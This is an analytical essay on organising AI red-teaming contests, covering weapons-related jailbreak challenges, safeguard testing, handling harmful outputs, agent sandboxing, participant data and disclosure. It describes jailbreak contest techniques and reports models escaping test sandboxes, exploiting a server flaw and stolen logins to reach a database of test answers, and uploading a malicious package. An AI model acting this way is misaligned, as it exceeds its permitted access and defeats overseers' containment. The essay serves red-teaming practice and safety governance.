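The case for open weapons challenges is that the answers they elicit add little to anyone's ability to make a weapon. Much of the relevant science is already in libraries and online, and written instructions do not provide ingredients, equipment or practical skill.

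*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, and a randomly chosen half could use leading AI models as well as the internet. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Among the model users, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

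But only nine people finished, so the result is imprecise. It is compatible with the models making success about four times less likely or 2.6 times more likely. The model users also tended to get further, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

A study of biology work done on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards.

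The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do is different from being able to do it. The laboratory trial is less reassuring than it looks, because a leaked answer could reach someone who already has the practical skills and lacks only the knowledge.

Information that is already public can still add risk. Bostrom pointed out that an attacker has to search through many possible methods, so drawing attention to a promising one helps the attacker. A contest that scores answers for detail partly sorts the promising methods from the rest.

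Both studies used models from 2025, and developers' assessments have since become more worrying. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had also concluded that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These judgments are Anthropic's own, and MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, urged the company to commission independent assessments.

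Not every recent model is so capable. In a small trial for its *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI had novices use either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The company concluded that neither model gave them material help. However, the trial included no laboratory work, and the sample was so small that one unusual result had a large influence on the findings.

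An attacker can also choose whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes large differences between developers. An extra answer from a poorly protected model may therefore add little. The argument that the information is already available from public sources was reasonable for a weak chatbot in 2023, but an organiser should not rely on it for a leading model at the end of 2026. Before the organiser lets strangers collect accurate answers from a model, its developer should have to show that those answers would add nothing.

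### How organisers have run weapons-related tests

In January 2025, Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025) listed chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) content under the beginner track of its planned contest. The CBRNE track that opened later that year, with OpenAI as a sponsor, required no experience. Learn Prompting invited readers to trick a model into giving instructions for "chemical weapons like Anthrax and Ricin". Anthrax is a bacterial disease, not a chemical weapon, so a biologist probably had not reviewed the invitation.

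The track's original $50,000 was split into $15,000 for successful jailbreaks, $20,000 for the shortest ones and $15,000 for the funniest, strangest or most unusual. In June, Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool* announced an extension. Three of the new challenges rewarded reusable jailbreaks that worked on a variety of harmful requests. The fourth had 18 requests, and a solution counted for less as more people found it. Participants therefore earned more for jailbreaks that were novel or worked on more requests, qualities that make a jailbreak useful to both developers and criminals. Learn Prompting did not explain in these announcements who would read the answers or how it would store them.

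Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an invited test and an open test of the company's classifiers, which are filters that check what goes into and comes out of a model. In the invited test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. None succeeded, but this early version of the classifiers also refused too many harmless requests.

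For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get an improved version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four entries passed all eight questions, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. This doesn't prove that open tests work better than invited ones, because Anthropic had made the filters less strict and participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether they had succeeded.

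All 339 participants passed the first question, so by the grader's standard, hundreds of strangers obtained a harmful level of detail about chemical weapons. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than the Claude models of 2026. The same design would be much more dangerous with a model that Anthropic believes could help someone make a known weapon.

OpenAI restricted its biology bounties to people it had vetted. OpenAI (2025) opened applications for the first in July 2025, offering $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prize and asked applicants for their affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Successful applicants signed a confidentiality agreement covering all prompts, answers and findings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge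 to five questions. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a continuing private programme and raised the top prize to $50,000.

Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that every model on the company's public Arena has guardrails. Models without guardrails sometimes appear in private contests for developers, where the company vets participants and has them sign confidentiality agreements.

| Test | Who took part | Prizes | Who saw the outputs |
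|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt CBRNE track, 2025 | Anyone | $50,000, later $65,000 | Participants; Learn Prompting did not announce who else |
| Anthropic's invited test | 183 active participants | Up to $15,000 | Participants and Anthropic |
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | Anyone; 339 counted | $55,000 for four winning entries | Participants, an automated grader, and staff who reviewed its records |
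| OpenAI's biology bounties, 2025–26 | Vetted applicants and invited experts | Top prize $25,000, later $50,000 | Participants and OpenAI, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Gray Swan's public relaunch contest, October 2026 | Adults in an open online community | $300,000 | Participants and Gray Swan |
| Gray Swan's private contests | Vetted participants | Varies by contract | People bound by confidentiality agreements |

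### Excluding weapons

A general public event should exclude weapons instructions unless a developer can explain what it needs to learn from a crowd. The organiser can still test for abuse, fraud and misinformation. The event will then produce no evidence about weapons safeguards, but specialists can often supply it with much less exposure.

Excluding all of biology would be excessive. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes 542 test prompts that experts sorted into three levels of risk. The highest level covers topics that SecureBio thinks models should restrict. The middle level covers research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers biology that should be open to everyone. An organiser could allow only the lowest level and ask a biologist to check any challenge near the boundary.

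The organiser cannot assume that a model will refuse the excluded topics. SecureBio found that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, so a rehearsal a month before the event isn't enough. Someone with suitable training should repeat a short check on the morning of the event.

### Using a proxy task

In a proxy task, participants attack the same safeguard as in a dangerous challenge, but success produces something harmless. In a simple example from 2023, HackAPrompt contestants tried to make models print a particular phrase. A proxy for weapons instructions needs to be closer to the real problem.

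Anthropic trains its classifiers using a written list of allowed and forbidden content. A developer with a similar system could forbid an invented cake recipe and award points to anyone who extracts the exact quantities. The developer would learn how people get past its filters and how long that takes, and judges could read every answer safely.

A contest to extract a cake recipe would not show the developer whether its model gives accurate weapons advice, or whether the winning prompts would also work for a nerve agent. The model may have been trained for years to refuse weapons questions but for only a week to protect the recipe. A few vetted specialists should therefore try the winning prompts on real weapons questions in private. If 18 out of 20 work, the recipe was a good proxy and the developer has a serious problem. If only one works, the contest revealed little about weapons. Since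 some prompts may work on both, the organiser has to keep them confidential even though the contest answers were harmless.

Researchers also use proxies to measure what people or models can do, rather than whether safeguards hold. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study worked with a virus that is commonly used in gene therapy and does not cause disease. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulated laboratory test in which OpenAI's model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms.

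### Hiding or shortening the answers

If a proxy would be too unrealistic, the event's software could hide the answer from the participant and report only whether the safeguard failed. It could also show the first few words, which are often enough to recognise a refusal. This would test the developer's safeguards realistically without giving participants weapons instructions.

An automated grader can read the answers so that volunteer judges don't have to. *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of test prompts on national security and public safety, includes a marking guide for each question so that a model can grade the answers. Anthropic's grader compared each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards. It declined to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26%. These technical failures were rare, but these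 figures don't measure how often the grader misjudged whether an answer was correct. The marking guides and comparison answers can be dangerous, so the organiser needs to protect them too.

The score itself can reveal the quality of a harmful answer. Anthropic noted that a real attacker could test that quality only by trying to follow the answer, whereas participants got a verdict from the grader. An organiser can reduce this problem by reporting whether the safeguard failed but not grading the answer's accuracy, and by delaying the score until the developer has looked at the prompt.

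If the model's reply is hidden, participants can't learn from it, notice a fault that the marking guide missed, or argue effectively against the rejection of a submission. Hiding the reply also does little good if a participant can type the same prompt into the public version of the model at home. The developer should therefore use a version that differs from its public product, or be ready to block successful prompts before participants learn that they worked.

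### Admitting only vetted people

Some questions need real answers and people who can understand them. A small expert team at SecureBio found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra without inviting hundreds of people to exploit it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused requests for help with evading screening when OpenAI switched off the separate biological filters. Versions with all their safeguards refused throughout. Before the public release in November 2026, SecureBio reported the fault and OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

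Vetting should cover a person's identity, relevant experience, reason for taking part and ability to keep material secure. Working for a respected employer is not enough to qualify someone. In September 2026, Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. The cases do not prove that any of the scientists wanted to build a weapon, but they are a reason for organisers to ask what applicants plan to do as well as where they work.

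A closed test also misses people with unusual talents. Valen Tagliabue, the first person to pass all eight levels of Anthropic's public test, came to red-teaming from psychology and biology, according to Yanni in *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI*. An application process that required a security career might have excluded him. Organisers can instead find such people through an open proxy contest, then vet the best performers for the dangerous work. Gray Swan similarly invites its top public contestants to private tests.

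### Handling a successful answer

Under any design, a model may still produce a convincing answer about weapons. An ordinary judge should stop reading as soon as the topic is clear and mark the submission as restricted. Judges should not check the answer by searching the internet, pasting it into another AI model or asking a knowledgeable friend. Each of these spreads the information, and a second model might correct any mistakes in it.

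The organiser and developer should agree beforehand on a specialist to assess accuracy and novelty. The specialist needs to report only a rating for each and whether the fault is urgent, and must not fill in missing steps. Nobody should test a recipe in a laboratory to decide whether to award a prize.

The software should move the conversation to an encrypted store that only two or three named people can open, and record each time they open it. It should stop automatic copies to the judges' queue, the university team and any public leaderboard. Staff can refer to the conversation by number instead of quoting it in emails and meetings. Unlike child sexual abuse material, weapons instructions are often legal to hold briefly for safety work. But in Britain, possessing information useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse can be a crime, so a lawyer should check the storage plan in advance.

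The developer needs to know immediately, because it may be able to block the prompt within hours. It should receive one secure copy through a named contact. The organiser can delete its own copy once the developer has reproduced the fault and the lawyer has confirmed that nobody needs the evidence. Deletion has to include backups, exported spreadsheets and the grader's own records. If backups expire automatically after 30 days, the organiser should record that date and not claim to have deleted everything sooner.

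The organiser should tell the police about any immediate physical danger and any sign that someone intends to use the information, such as naming a target or asking where to buy the ingredients. The organiser does not need to call them every time a participant succeeds, since success was the purpose of the challenge. A named safety lead should decide whether to call, with a lawyer's advice and without waiting for a sponsor's approval.

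Participants may keep a copy of an output by photographing it or using a browser extension, sometimes just out of habit. Staff should ask calmly what they have kept and whom they have sent it to, then watch them delete it from the device and any online backup. Staff have no right to search a volunteer's phone by force. If someone refuses, the organiser can withhold a prize under rules the participant accepted beforehand, and must tell the developer that a copy exists. A threatening public announcement would probably make matters worse, since Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can make it more attractive. For a closed weapons test, keeping phones out of the room is much easier than recovering copies afterwards.

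### When the harmful result is an action

An AI agent can do harm before a judge reads the transcript, and deleting it afterwards will not undo a data theft or a break-in. The organiser therefore has to contain the agent before anyone attacks it.

Agent contests are still worth running. NIST, the US standards agency, considers them a unique way to assess how well AI systems withstand attackers. But their scale makes supervision difficult. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025, people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times (Gray Swan, 2025). That averages about 42 attempts a minute for 30 days. Expert judges from British and American government institutes could review disputed results, but no panel could watch every action as it happened.

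Gray Swan runs agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that imitates real websites and services. Company staff and outside testers attack the sandbox to see whether an agent could escape, and Gray Swan monitors agents for signs of escape. A person must direct each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is barred from that contest and future ones.

The rules also limit what people may attack. Gray Swan told participants in its jailbreaking contest at DEF CON 2025 not to commit illegal acts or disrupt outside systems. Its *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025) had participants use coding agents to break into computer networks, but only on systems built for the contest. Participants had to keep their methods private for 30 days after the contest ended. That period may be too short if someone finds an unknown flaw in real open-source software, because its volunteer maintainers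 may need longer to fix it. A better rule would require participants to report such a flaw to the maintainers and keep it private until the maintainers had fixed it.

Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how such precautions can fail. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and placed them in an isolated environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then used stolen login details and further flaws to reach a Hugging Face database that held the test's answers.

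The attack lasted a weekend, and investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI then reported the server flaw, tightened its controls and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer, and CBS News covered the fourth in September. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but the people who ran the tests had connected them to the internet through a configuration error, so the models had no technical barrier to overcome. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

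An organiser of a small public event is unlikely to build a stronger sandbox than OpenAI's, so it should install all the software beforehand and disconnect the test network completely. An agent can escape even through a server that only supplies packages. The network should contain no real passwords or personal data. Where possible, the agent should use imitation tools that record its attempts to send an email or make a payment without carrying them out. This makes the test less realistic, because an agent might behave differently with a real inbox, but the organiser still learns whether an attacker can make the agent attempt a harmful action.

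If the developer wants an agent to control a real tool, the event should keep the agent's normal safeguards in place and admit only a few trained participants. Staff must be able to cut the agent's power and network connection without relying on the agent to stop itself. They also need a list of outside organisations to call if something escapes, and someone must stay on duty, including overnight, until every agent is off.

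### One incident at the hypothetical event

The hypothetical event excludes weapons and uses chatbots without access to other software. On the first morning, a participant in the fraud category asks for a letter from a fake chemical supplier. The model adds what looks like a method for making a toxic gas. The participant sends a friend a photo of the screen as a joke, then realises it might be serious and raises a hand.

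A staff member switches off the monitor without reading the rest. They write down the time, laptop number and model, then move the participant to another laptop and give them extra time. By 10:45 the safety lead has removed the model from the fraud category and locked the conversation. The lead then calls the developer's named contact.

The participant deletes the photograph from the phone, its deleted-items folder and an online backup while a member of staff watches. At the lead's request, the participant asks the friend to delete the picture too, without explaining what it shows. The friend agrees, but nobody can check, so the lead records the second copy as probably deleted and tells the developer.

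At 12:30 the event's appointed chemist opens the conversation on an offline computer. The chemist judges that the method is mostly accurate but leaves out an important step and contains nothing beyond a standard textbook. In the written assessment, the chemist puts only "partly accurate, low novelty". The safety lead and lawyer decide not to call the police, because the participant had not asked for the method, reported it within minutes and showed no wish to use it. They record that reasoning.

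The developer repeats the prompt ten times that afternoon and gets similar instructions four times. Overnight it adds a filter, then runs the prompt 100 times without another failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for that exact prompt is probably below 3%, but nobody has tested other wordings properly. The organiser keeps the model out of the fraud category on the second day, accepting that the category's results will cover only three models.

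Two weeks later, the developer confirms in writing that it has finished investigating. The organiser deletes its copy of the conversation, and the last backup expires 30 days later. The university team receives a note explaining why one conversation is missing. The organiser keeps a one-page record of the times, decisions and chemist's rating, without the prompt or the answer. Staff tell the participant that the developer has added a filter and that their points still count. The safety lead closes the incident on the day the backup expires.

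## Settling who owns the data and what is published

When the hypothetical event ends, the organiser holds about 2,300 conversations that participants, developers and researchers may all want to control. To settle their claims, the organiser has to ask who owns the text, who may use it, whose personal details it contains and who decides whether to publish it. Each question can have a different answer, though people often treat them as one.

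Suppose a nurse writes a long prompt that mentions her hospital and asks a model for false claims about a named mayor. She probably owns the copyright in the prompt, and the organiser may use it if she has granted a licence. The conversation also contains personal information about her and about the mayor, who has not agreed to its use. Whether anyone may publish the conversation depends partly on what the organiser promised the developers. The nurse cannot waive the mayor's rights by licensing her prompt, and if she has promised to keep it secret, she must still do so even though she owns it.

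Participants should read the terms on use and secrecy more closely than the terms on ownership. Copyright protects a jailbreak's wording but not its technique, so anyone who reads it can reword it and use the same trick. A very short prompt may not qualify for copyright, and in the United States, text that a model wrote without human authorship does not qualify. Secrecy matters because an attack is worth money mostly to people who see it before others do.

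### What contestants agree to

The terms that HackAPrompt entrants accepted, posted as Prompt Labs' *HackAPrompt 2023 Challenge Rules* (2023), had no clause on ownership and granted no explicit licence. Prompt Labs simply announced that it planned to open-source all submissions after anonymising them. It defined anonymising as leaving out email addresses and other personal details that entrants supplied alongside their prompts. Entrants also had to acknowledge that "any PII submitted as part of their prompts will be released". (PII is personally identifying information.)

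The definition was candid, but it is not what most people mean by "anonymous". Schulhoff, in *Announcing HackAPrompt 1.0*, later called the release "an anonymized dataset", and a reader who had not seen the definition would reasonably assume that it contained nobody's personal details. An entrant who typed a colleague's phone number into a prompt also could not agree to its release on the colleague's behalf.

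The promise also covered only "submissions". Of the roughly 602,000 prompts that Schulhoff and colleagues released, 93% came from the playground, a page where contestants tested prompts before submitting them. Some contestants may not have considered an abandoned attempt a submission. The playground prompts at least carry no user identifier, but the 41,596 submitted prompts are grouped so that researchers can study how one person attacked several challenges.

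Gray Swan asks much more of Arena contestants, who give the company and its partners a worldwide licence "to use and share the submission for any purpose". That is broad enough to cover training a model or selling a collection of attacks. Contestants keep their copyright, but they have to confirm that no employer has a conflicting claim, which a security engineer might need to check. Gray Swan's customers give it a narrower permission. Under the 2024 terms for its AI services, the company may use their prompts and the replies to run and improve those services, comply with the law and enforce its policies.

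Developers can take even narrower rights over work from their own events. OpenAI's *Hackathon terms* (2022) covered general programming events, not jailbreaking contests. Entrants kept ownership of their work and let OpenAI copy, display and distribute it, but the company could modify it only for formatting. These terms suit a company that wants to show off entrants' projects, but would not have suited OpenAI's later biology bounties, which were confidential.

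| Terms | Who owns the entry | Permitted use | Training and resale | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt 2023 | Not stated | Public release of all submissions | No limits stated | No procedure |
| Gray Swan's Arena | The contestant | Any purpose, by the company and its partners | Broad enough to allow both | The licence is irrevocable |
| OpenAI's 2022 hackathons | The entrant | Copying, display and distribution | Changes for formatting only | The licence is irrevocable |

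None of these terms would suit the hypothetical event, because its notice promises that participants can have their conversations deleted until a set date. The event's licence should allow the data to be used only for research, judging the contest and repairing the four models. It should forbid selling the data and end for any conversation that a participant withdraws by that date.

### Personal data in the logs

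Even with a licence, an organiser subject to EU or UK data protection law needs a legal basis for holding personal data, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and must keep the data secure and delete it when the purpose ends. Participants can ask for a copy of their data and often for its erasure, with some exceptions for research. The law gives extra protection to information about ethnicity, health or political opinions. Elicitation logs can easily contain such information, for example when a participant bases a prompt on racist abuse they have received. People named in prompts also have rights, even if the organiser has no way to contact them.

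Erasure works only while the organiser knows who has the data. Suppose a participant realises after publication that one of her conversations names her sister. The organiser can delete it and post a new version, but everyone who downloaded the old version still has the conversation, and anyone who compares the two versions can see what was removed. EU law requires an organisation that has published personal data to take reasonable steps to tell others about an erasure request, but the organiser cannot notify people it is unable to identify. If somebody has trained a model on the data, deleting the file will not change the model.

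Other people copy and reuse public datasets. At least one later collection of attack prompts includes examples from HackAPrompt, and a second website hosts a copy of AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Dataset*, which contains all the raw data from the 2024 contest at DEF CON.

Data can also leak before anyone decides to publish it. At DEF CON 2023, the contest ran on Scale AI's remote servers, and the crowded conference network kept losing data. AI Village explains that on the Friday morning, some logins used up a person's registration code before creating an account. Scale fixed this by replacing several of the browser's PUT requests to the server with a GET request. The GET request carried the login information in the web address instead of in the body of the request, where a PUT request normally carries it. Servers usually record web addresses but seldom record bodies, so people's email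 addresses and passwords ended up in the logs.

Encryption stopped other people on the conference network from reading the addresses, but the computers at either end could still store them. AI Village removed the passwords from its security logs, and Scale assured the group that it had cleaned its logs too. AI Village reported no misuse, but many people reuse passwords, so a leak from a contest can expose their email or bank accounts.

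The organisers could have avoided most of this risk by not asking for the information. The researchers who studied hackers in Bangkok and Turin gave each player a random username and password, which would be useless to a thief after the event. The organiser of the hypothetical event should do the same and keep the list of names offline. After any emergency repair, staff should log in with a fake account and search the logs for its password.

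Removing names does not always make people anonymous. In *Putting Privacy to the Test*, Jansen, Ulmann and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the 12 privacy experts who had taken part in a study by Jansen and others. Jansen first replaced the participants' codewords with random numbers. A colleague then searched the freelancing site where Jansen had recruited them, filtered for unusual characteristics and found four by name, whose public profiles listed the study as work experience. The colleague could then see how well each had done and personal details that some had left off their profiles.

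Jansen then grouped countries into larger regions and separated the demographic details from the test results. A second colleague spent about eight hours on the new version and still identified two people, using countries of residence that Jansen had overlooked in an accompanying file. This time the colleague could not link either person to their results, even by comparing writing styles. One study of 12 people cannot show how often participants would be identified. But contestants have even more reason to advertise that they took part, and a public leaderboard makes them easier to find. An organiser should have somebody try the same attack before releasing any data.

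### Prizes for a few and data from everyone

HackAPrompt's prizes in 2023 were worth $37,500, including credits for sponsors' products. That works out to about $13 for each of its 2,800 contestants, 6 cents for each prompt in the released data, and 48 cents for each successful prompt. Anthropic estimated that it had paid the crowdworkers in its 2022 study at least $60,000, or more than $1.50 for each attack. McGregor and colleagues report that at DEF CON 2024 one participant won $2,350 of the $7,400 the judges paid out, while most of the other 494 won little or nothing.

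Sponsors can gain a lot from these events. In *Test Safety at Scale*, Gray Swan tells AI developers that over 23,000 people will test their models against "attacks that haven't been published yet", and that developers can cite the findings in safety reports and regulatory submissions. By the time of its 2025 contest at DEF CON, Gray Swan had awarded more than $300,000 across its arenas. Outsiders can't judge whether contestants receive a fair share without knowing what developers pay for the service.

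This is arguably a fair exchange because people enter by choice and gain more than money. A student at DEF CON 2023 told Singh and colleagues that many of her peers planned to start generative AI projects when they returned to college. Another was glad to be among "extremely intelligent people and learn so much". Valen Tagliabue, one of HackAPrompt's winners in 2023, later won $23,000 in Anthropic's public test, according to Learn Prompting. Races also give prizes only to the fastest runners, and people don't generally think the others have been cheated.

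But a failed attack is useful to a developer because it shows which safeguards worked, while a slow runner's time is of no use to the race's sponsor. Some participants also learn little. A participant in the Tulsa event thought that many people there were beginners who needed a gentler introduction, and compared the event to giving "caviar to a baby". An organiser who offers learning instead of money therefore has to teach, for example by explaining afterwards why the successful attacks worked.

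Learning and a chance to win seem fair compensation for an hour at an event that teaches people and shares its results, but they are too little for weeks of work on attacks that a company keeps private and sells. In the hypothetical event, paying 300 people the $40 fee would cost $12,000, or about $5 a conversation, which four AI developers could easily afford.

Crediting participants costs little. HackAPrompt's organisers listed four winners as co-authors of their paper, which won an award at a leading conference on language technology. However, credit can undermine participants' anonymity. If a dataset groups each person's prompts under one code, and a paper names who wrote one of those prompts, readers can work out who wrote the others in that group. Organisers should ask participants whether they want credit under their name, under a handle or not at all, and should remove credited prompts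 from their author's group before releasing the data.

### Telling developers first

Coordinated disclosure, a common practice in computer security, means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before making it public. In DEF CON's medical-device lab, for example, hackers report a flaw to the manufacturer immediately and can write about it publicly once the manufacturer has fixed it.

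The organisers of DEF CON 2023 adapted this for AI models, with secured laptops, anonymous models and a six-month delay. Six months is long by the standards of software security. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. A longer delay makes some sense for AI models, because developers may have to retrain a model and test it again. But after six months, the developer may have replaced the model, and its users will have had no warning in the meantime.

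Hiding the models' names stopped participants from singling out one company. GSMA also hides the names in its contest and disqualifies anyone who tries to find out who owns a model. But a participant who receives dangerous medical advice then cannot warn the people who use that model. Anonymity is reasonable during a contest, but the organiser should negotiate an end date for it.

DEF CON's 2024 contest was much more open. Everyone knew that the target was OLMo, and staff responsible for its safety judged reports in the room. They also changed its public documentation during the event. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that the documentation implied it could be used for this. The staff added a statement that it was unsuitable for legal advice. This took hours instead of months because they changed only the documentation and not the model.

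McGregor and colleagues concluded that developers have to state what a model is for, because otherwise nobody can show that it has failed, and that flaw reports have to cover the whole system, including any filters. During the contest, the judges discovered that instead of blocking harmful requests, OLMo's filter only prompted the model again with an instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. McGregor and colleagues would like accepted reports to go into a public database, like the one the US government keeps for software flaws.

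An obvious weakness of the 2024 event was that the developer's staff helped decide whether their own product was at fault. Volunteers argued the participants' side, and the Allen Institute for AI already publishes far more about its models than most developers do, but a company with more to lose might reject inconvenient reports. McGregor and colleagues also left open what developers should disclose and when. Tech Policy Press' *No Safety Without Standards* proposes a central body to oversee reports that affect national security and to arrange public disclosure where necessary. Until such a body exists, the organiser has to put disclosure dates in the contract.

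### When findings stay secret

Companies can keep findings secret long after fixing a flaw, or without fixing it. Consultants who test models for companies told Singh and colleagues that they rarely learned what happened to their findings. One recalled developers saying they might use the prompts to update safety filters, but the consultant could not tell whether they had. Another interviewee wanted red-teaming results to be as open as safety allows, and complained that companies decide for themselves what to report.

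Testers can also lose control over what they say. In November 2024, a group of artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's video model, briefly opened it to the public in protest. In an open letter, they said that OpenAI had invited them as testers and red-teamers, that hundreds of artists were working unpaid, and that the company had to approve every video before they could share it. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists had no obligation to give feedback. Both statements can be true, since testers who are free to leave may still be unable to tell anyone what they found.

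Public bodies also withhold findings. In October 2024, NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a two-day red-teaming exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that participants had found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, but that NIST had never published the finished report. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. The participants' results might have helped other organisations test their own systems.

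There are good arguments for some confidentiality. Singh and colleagues note that if organisations had to publish every result, they might choose easier tests or test less often. Some already take weak machines offline before a security test to avoid embarrassment. Publishing a flaw that nobody knows how to fix can help attackers more than users. These arguments support delaying publication or leaving out a working prompt, but they do not justify keeping the existence of a serious fault secret indefinitely.

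An organiser can protect both interests by limiting confidentiality to working prompts, harmful answers and a developer's trade secrets, and by setting a date when it ends. The agreement should never stop participants from talking about their own distress, seeking legal advice or reporting a crime. It should also let the organiser publish a general description of each fault on an agreed date, even if the developer hasn't fixed it.

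### Three decisions to release attack data

Anthropic published its crowdworkers' attacks in 2022 after writing out the arguments for and against. Other researchers could use the data to build filters and study how models fail, and few of them could afford to collect so much themselves. But somebody could train a harmful model on it, as a programmer had just done with posts from an offensive internet forum. Readers might find the text upsetting, journalists might pick out the worst examples, and the attacks might reveal weaknesses in other companies' models.

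Anthropic found 916 attacks that sought personal information. Some of the addresses in the models' replies were invented, but staff could not easily check whether other details, such as social security numbers, were real. They used a pattern-matching program to find anything that looked like personal information and removed it all, real or not. Anthropic consulted academics and people from three other companies before deciding that the benefits of publishing the data outweighed the risks. It still regretted making the decision largely alone, without a neutral forum.

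HackAPrompt's organisers had less to worry about because they had chosen harmless targets. They told sponsors before the contest that they would release the data and gave companies no advance access. Schulhoff and colleagues argued that jailbreaks were already easy to find online, that the data contained nothing harmful, and that publishing it would raise awareness and encourage companies to use models responsibly.

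The first argument leaves out the contest's discoveries, such as a new technique in which contestants filled most of the model's memory with padding so that it had room for only a short reply. The second is weaker than it sounds, because the organizers also wrote that they knew the data contained inappropriate language and had not read it all, and they did not clean it. Releasing the data was still defensible for prompts aimed at a harmless phrase, but the same reasoning would not support releasing 600,000 unread attempts to elicit racist abuse.

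The organisers of a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, had the easiest decision about what to publish. Some teams tried to stop a model from revealing a six-character secret, and others tried to extract it. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* describes the release of 137,063 chats, including 5,461 in which the attack succeeded. The organisers recognised that the chats could help people develop stronger attacks, but judged the risk very limited because the contest was so narrow. This seems right, since the secrets were worthless outside the contest.

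To get permission, the SaTML organisers put one sentence in the rules and on the chat page saying that they could use the chats for research and "potentially" open-source them. They then chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse or sell the data. A sentence that short may be enough when participants are trying to extract a random string, but it would not be enough for a nurse whose prompt mentions her hospital.

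HackAPrompt seems to have become more selective about what it publishes. In June 2026, its Hugging Face page listed the 2023 data and about 16,900 rows from a later track named after Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, but nothing from the 2025 weapons track. The page gives no reason, but withholding reusable jailbreaks would make sense.

Thal (2026), in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*, describes a compromise used by a Mozilla bug-reporting programme, which releases records weekly in two tiers. Most records name the affected model, the type of flaw and the person who found it, and summarise the risk. Only a small set that has passed a review also includes the working prompts and the model's replies.

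### A release decision for the hypothetical event

The organiser of the hypothetical event can publish everything, give approved researchers access to the conversations, or publish only a summary.

| Option | Main benefit | Main problem for this event |
|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone can download the conversations | Anyone can check the findings or build on them | Nobody can recall racist abuse, false claims about politicians or a participant's own words |
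| Gated: approved researchers can study them | Outsiders can still check the findings | Someone has to review applications for years, and may favour people from well-known institutions |
| Summary only: descriptions of faults and success rates | Little risk to participants or the public | Readers have to trust the organiser and the university team |

The organiser should provide gated access to the data and publish a summary for everyone. Open release is unsuitable because the topics are much more harmful than a secret string, and participants may have drawn on their own experience. With only a summary, outsiders could not check whether the university team had missed or exaggerated a fault.

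The consent notice has to mention this plan before the event, because otherwise participants would have agreed only to let the developers and the university team use their conversations. One extra sentence would do: "Approved researchers may also read your conversations after we remove names." The organiser should set the deletion deadline at 60 days after the event and share nothing with outside researchers before then.

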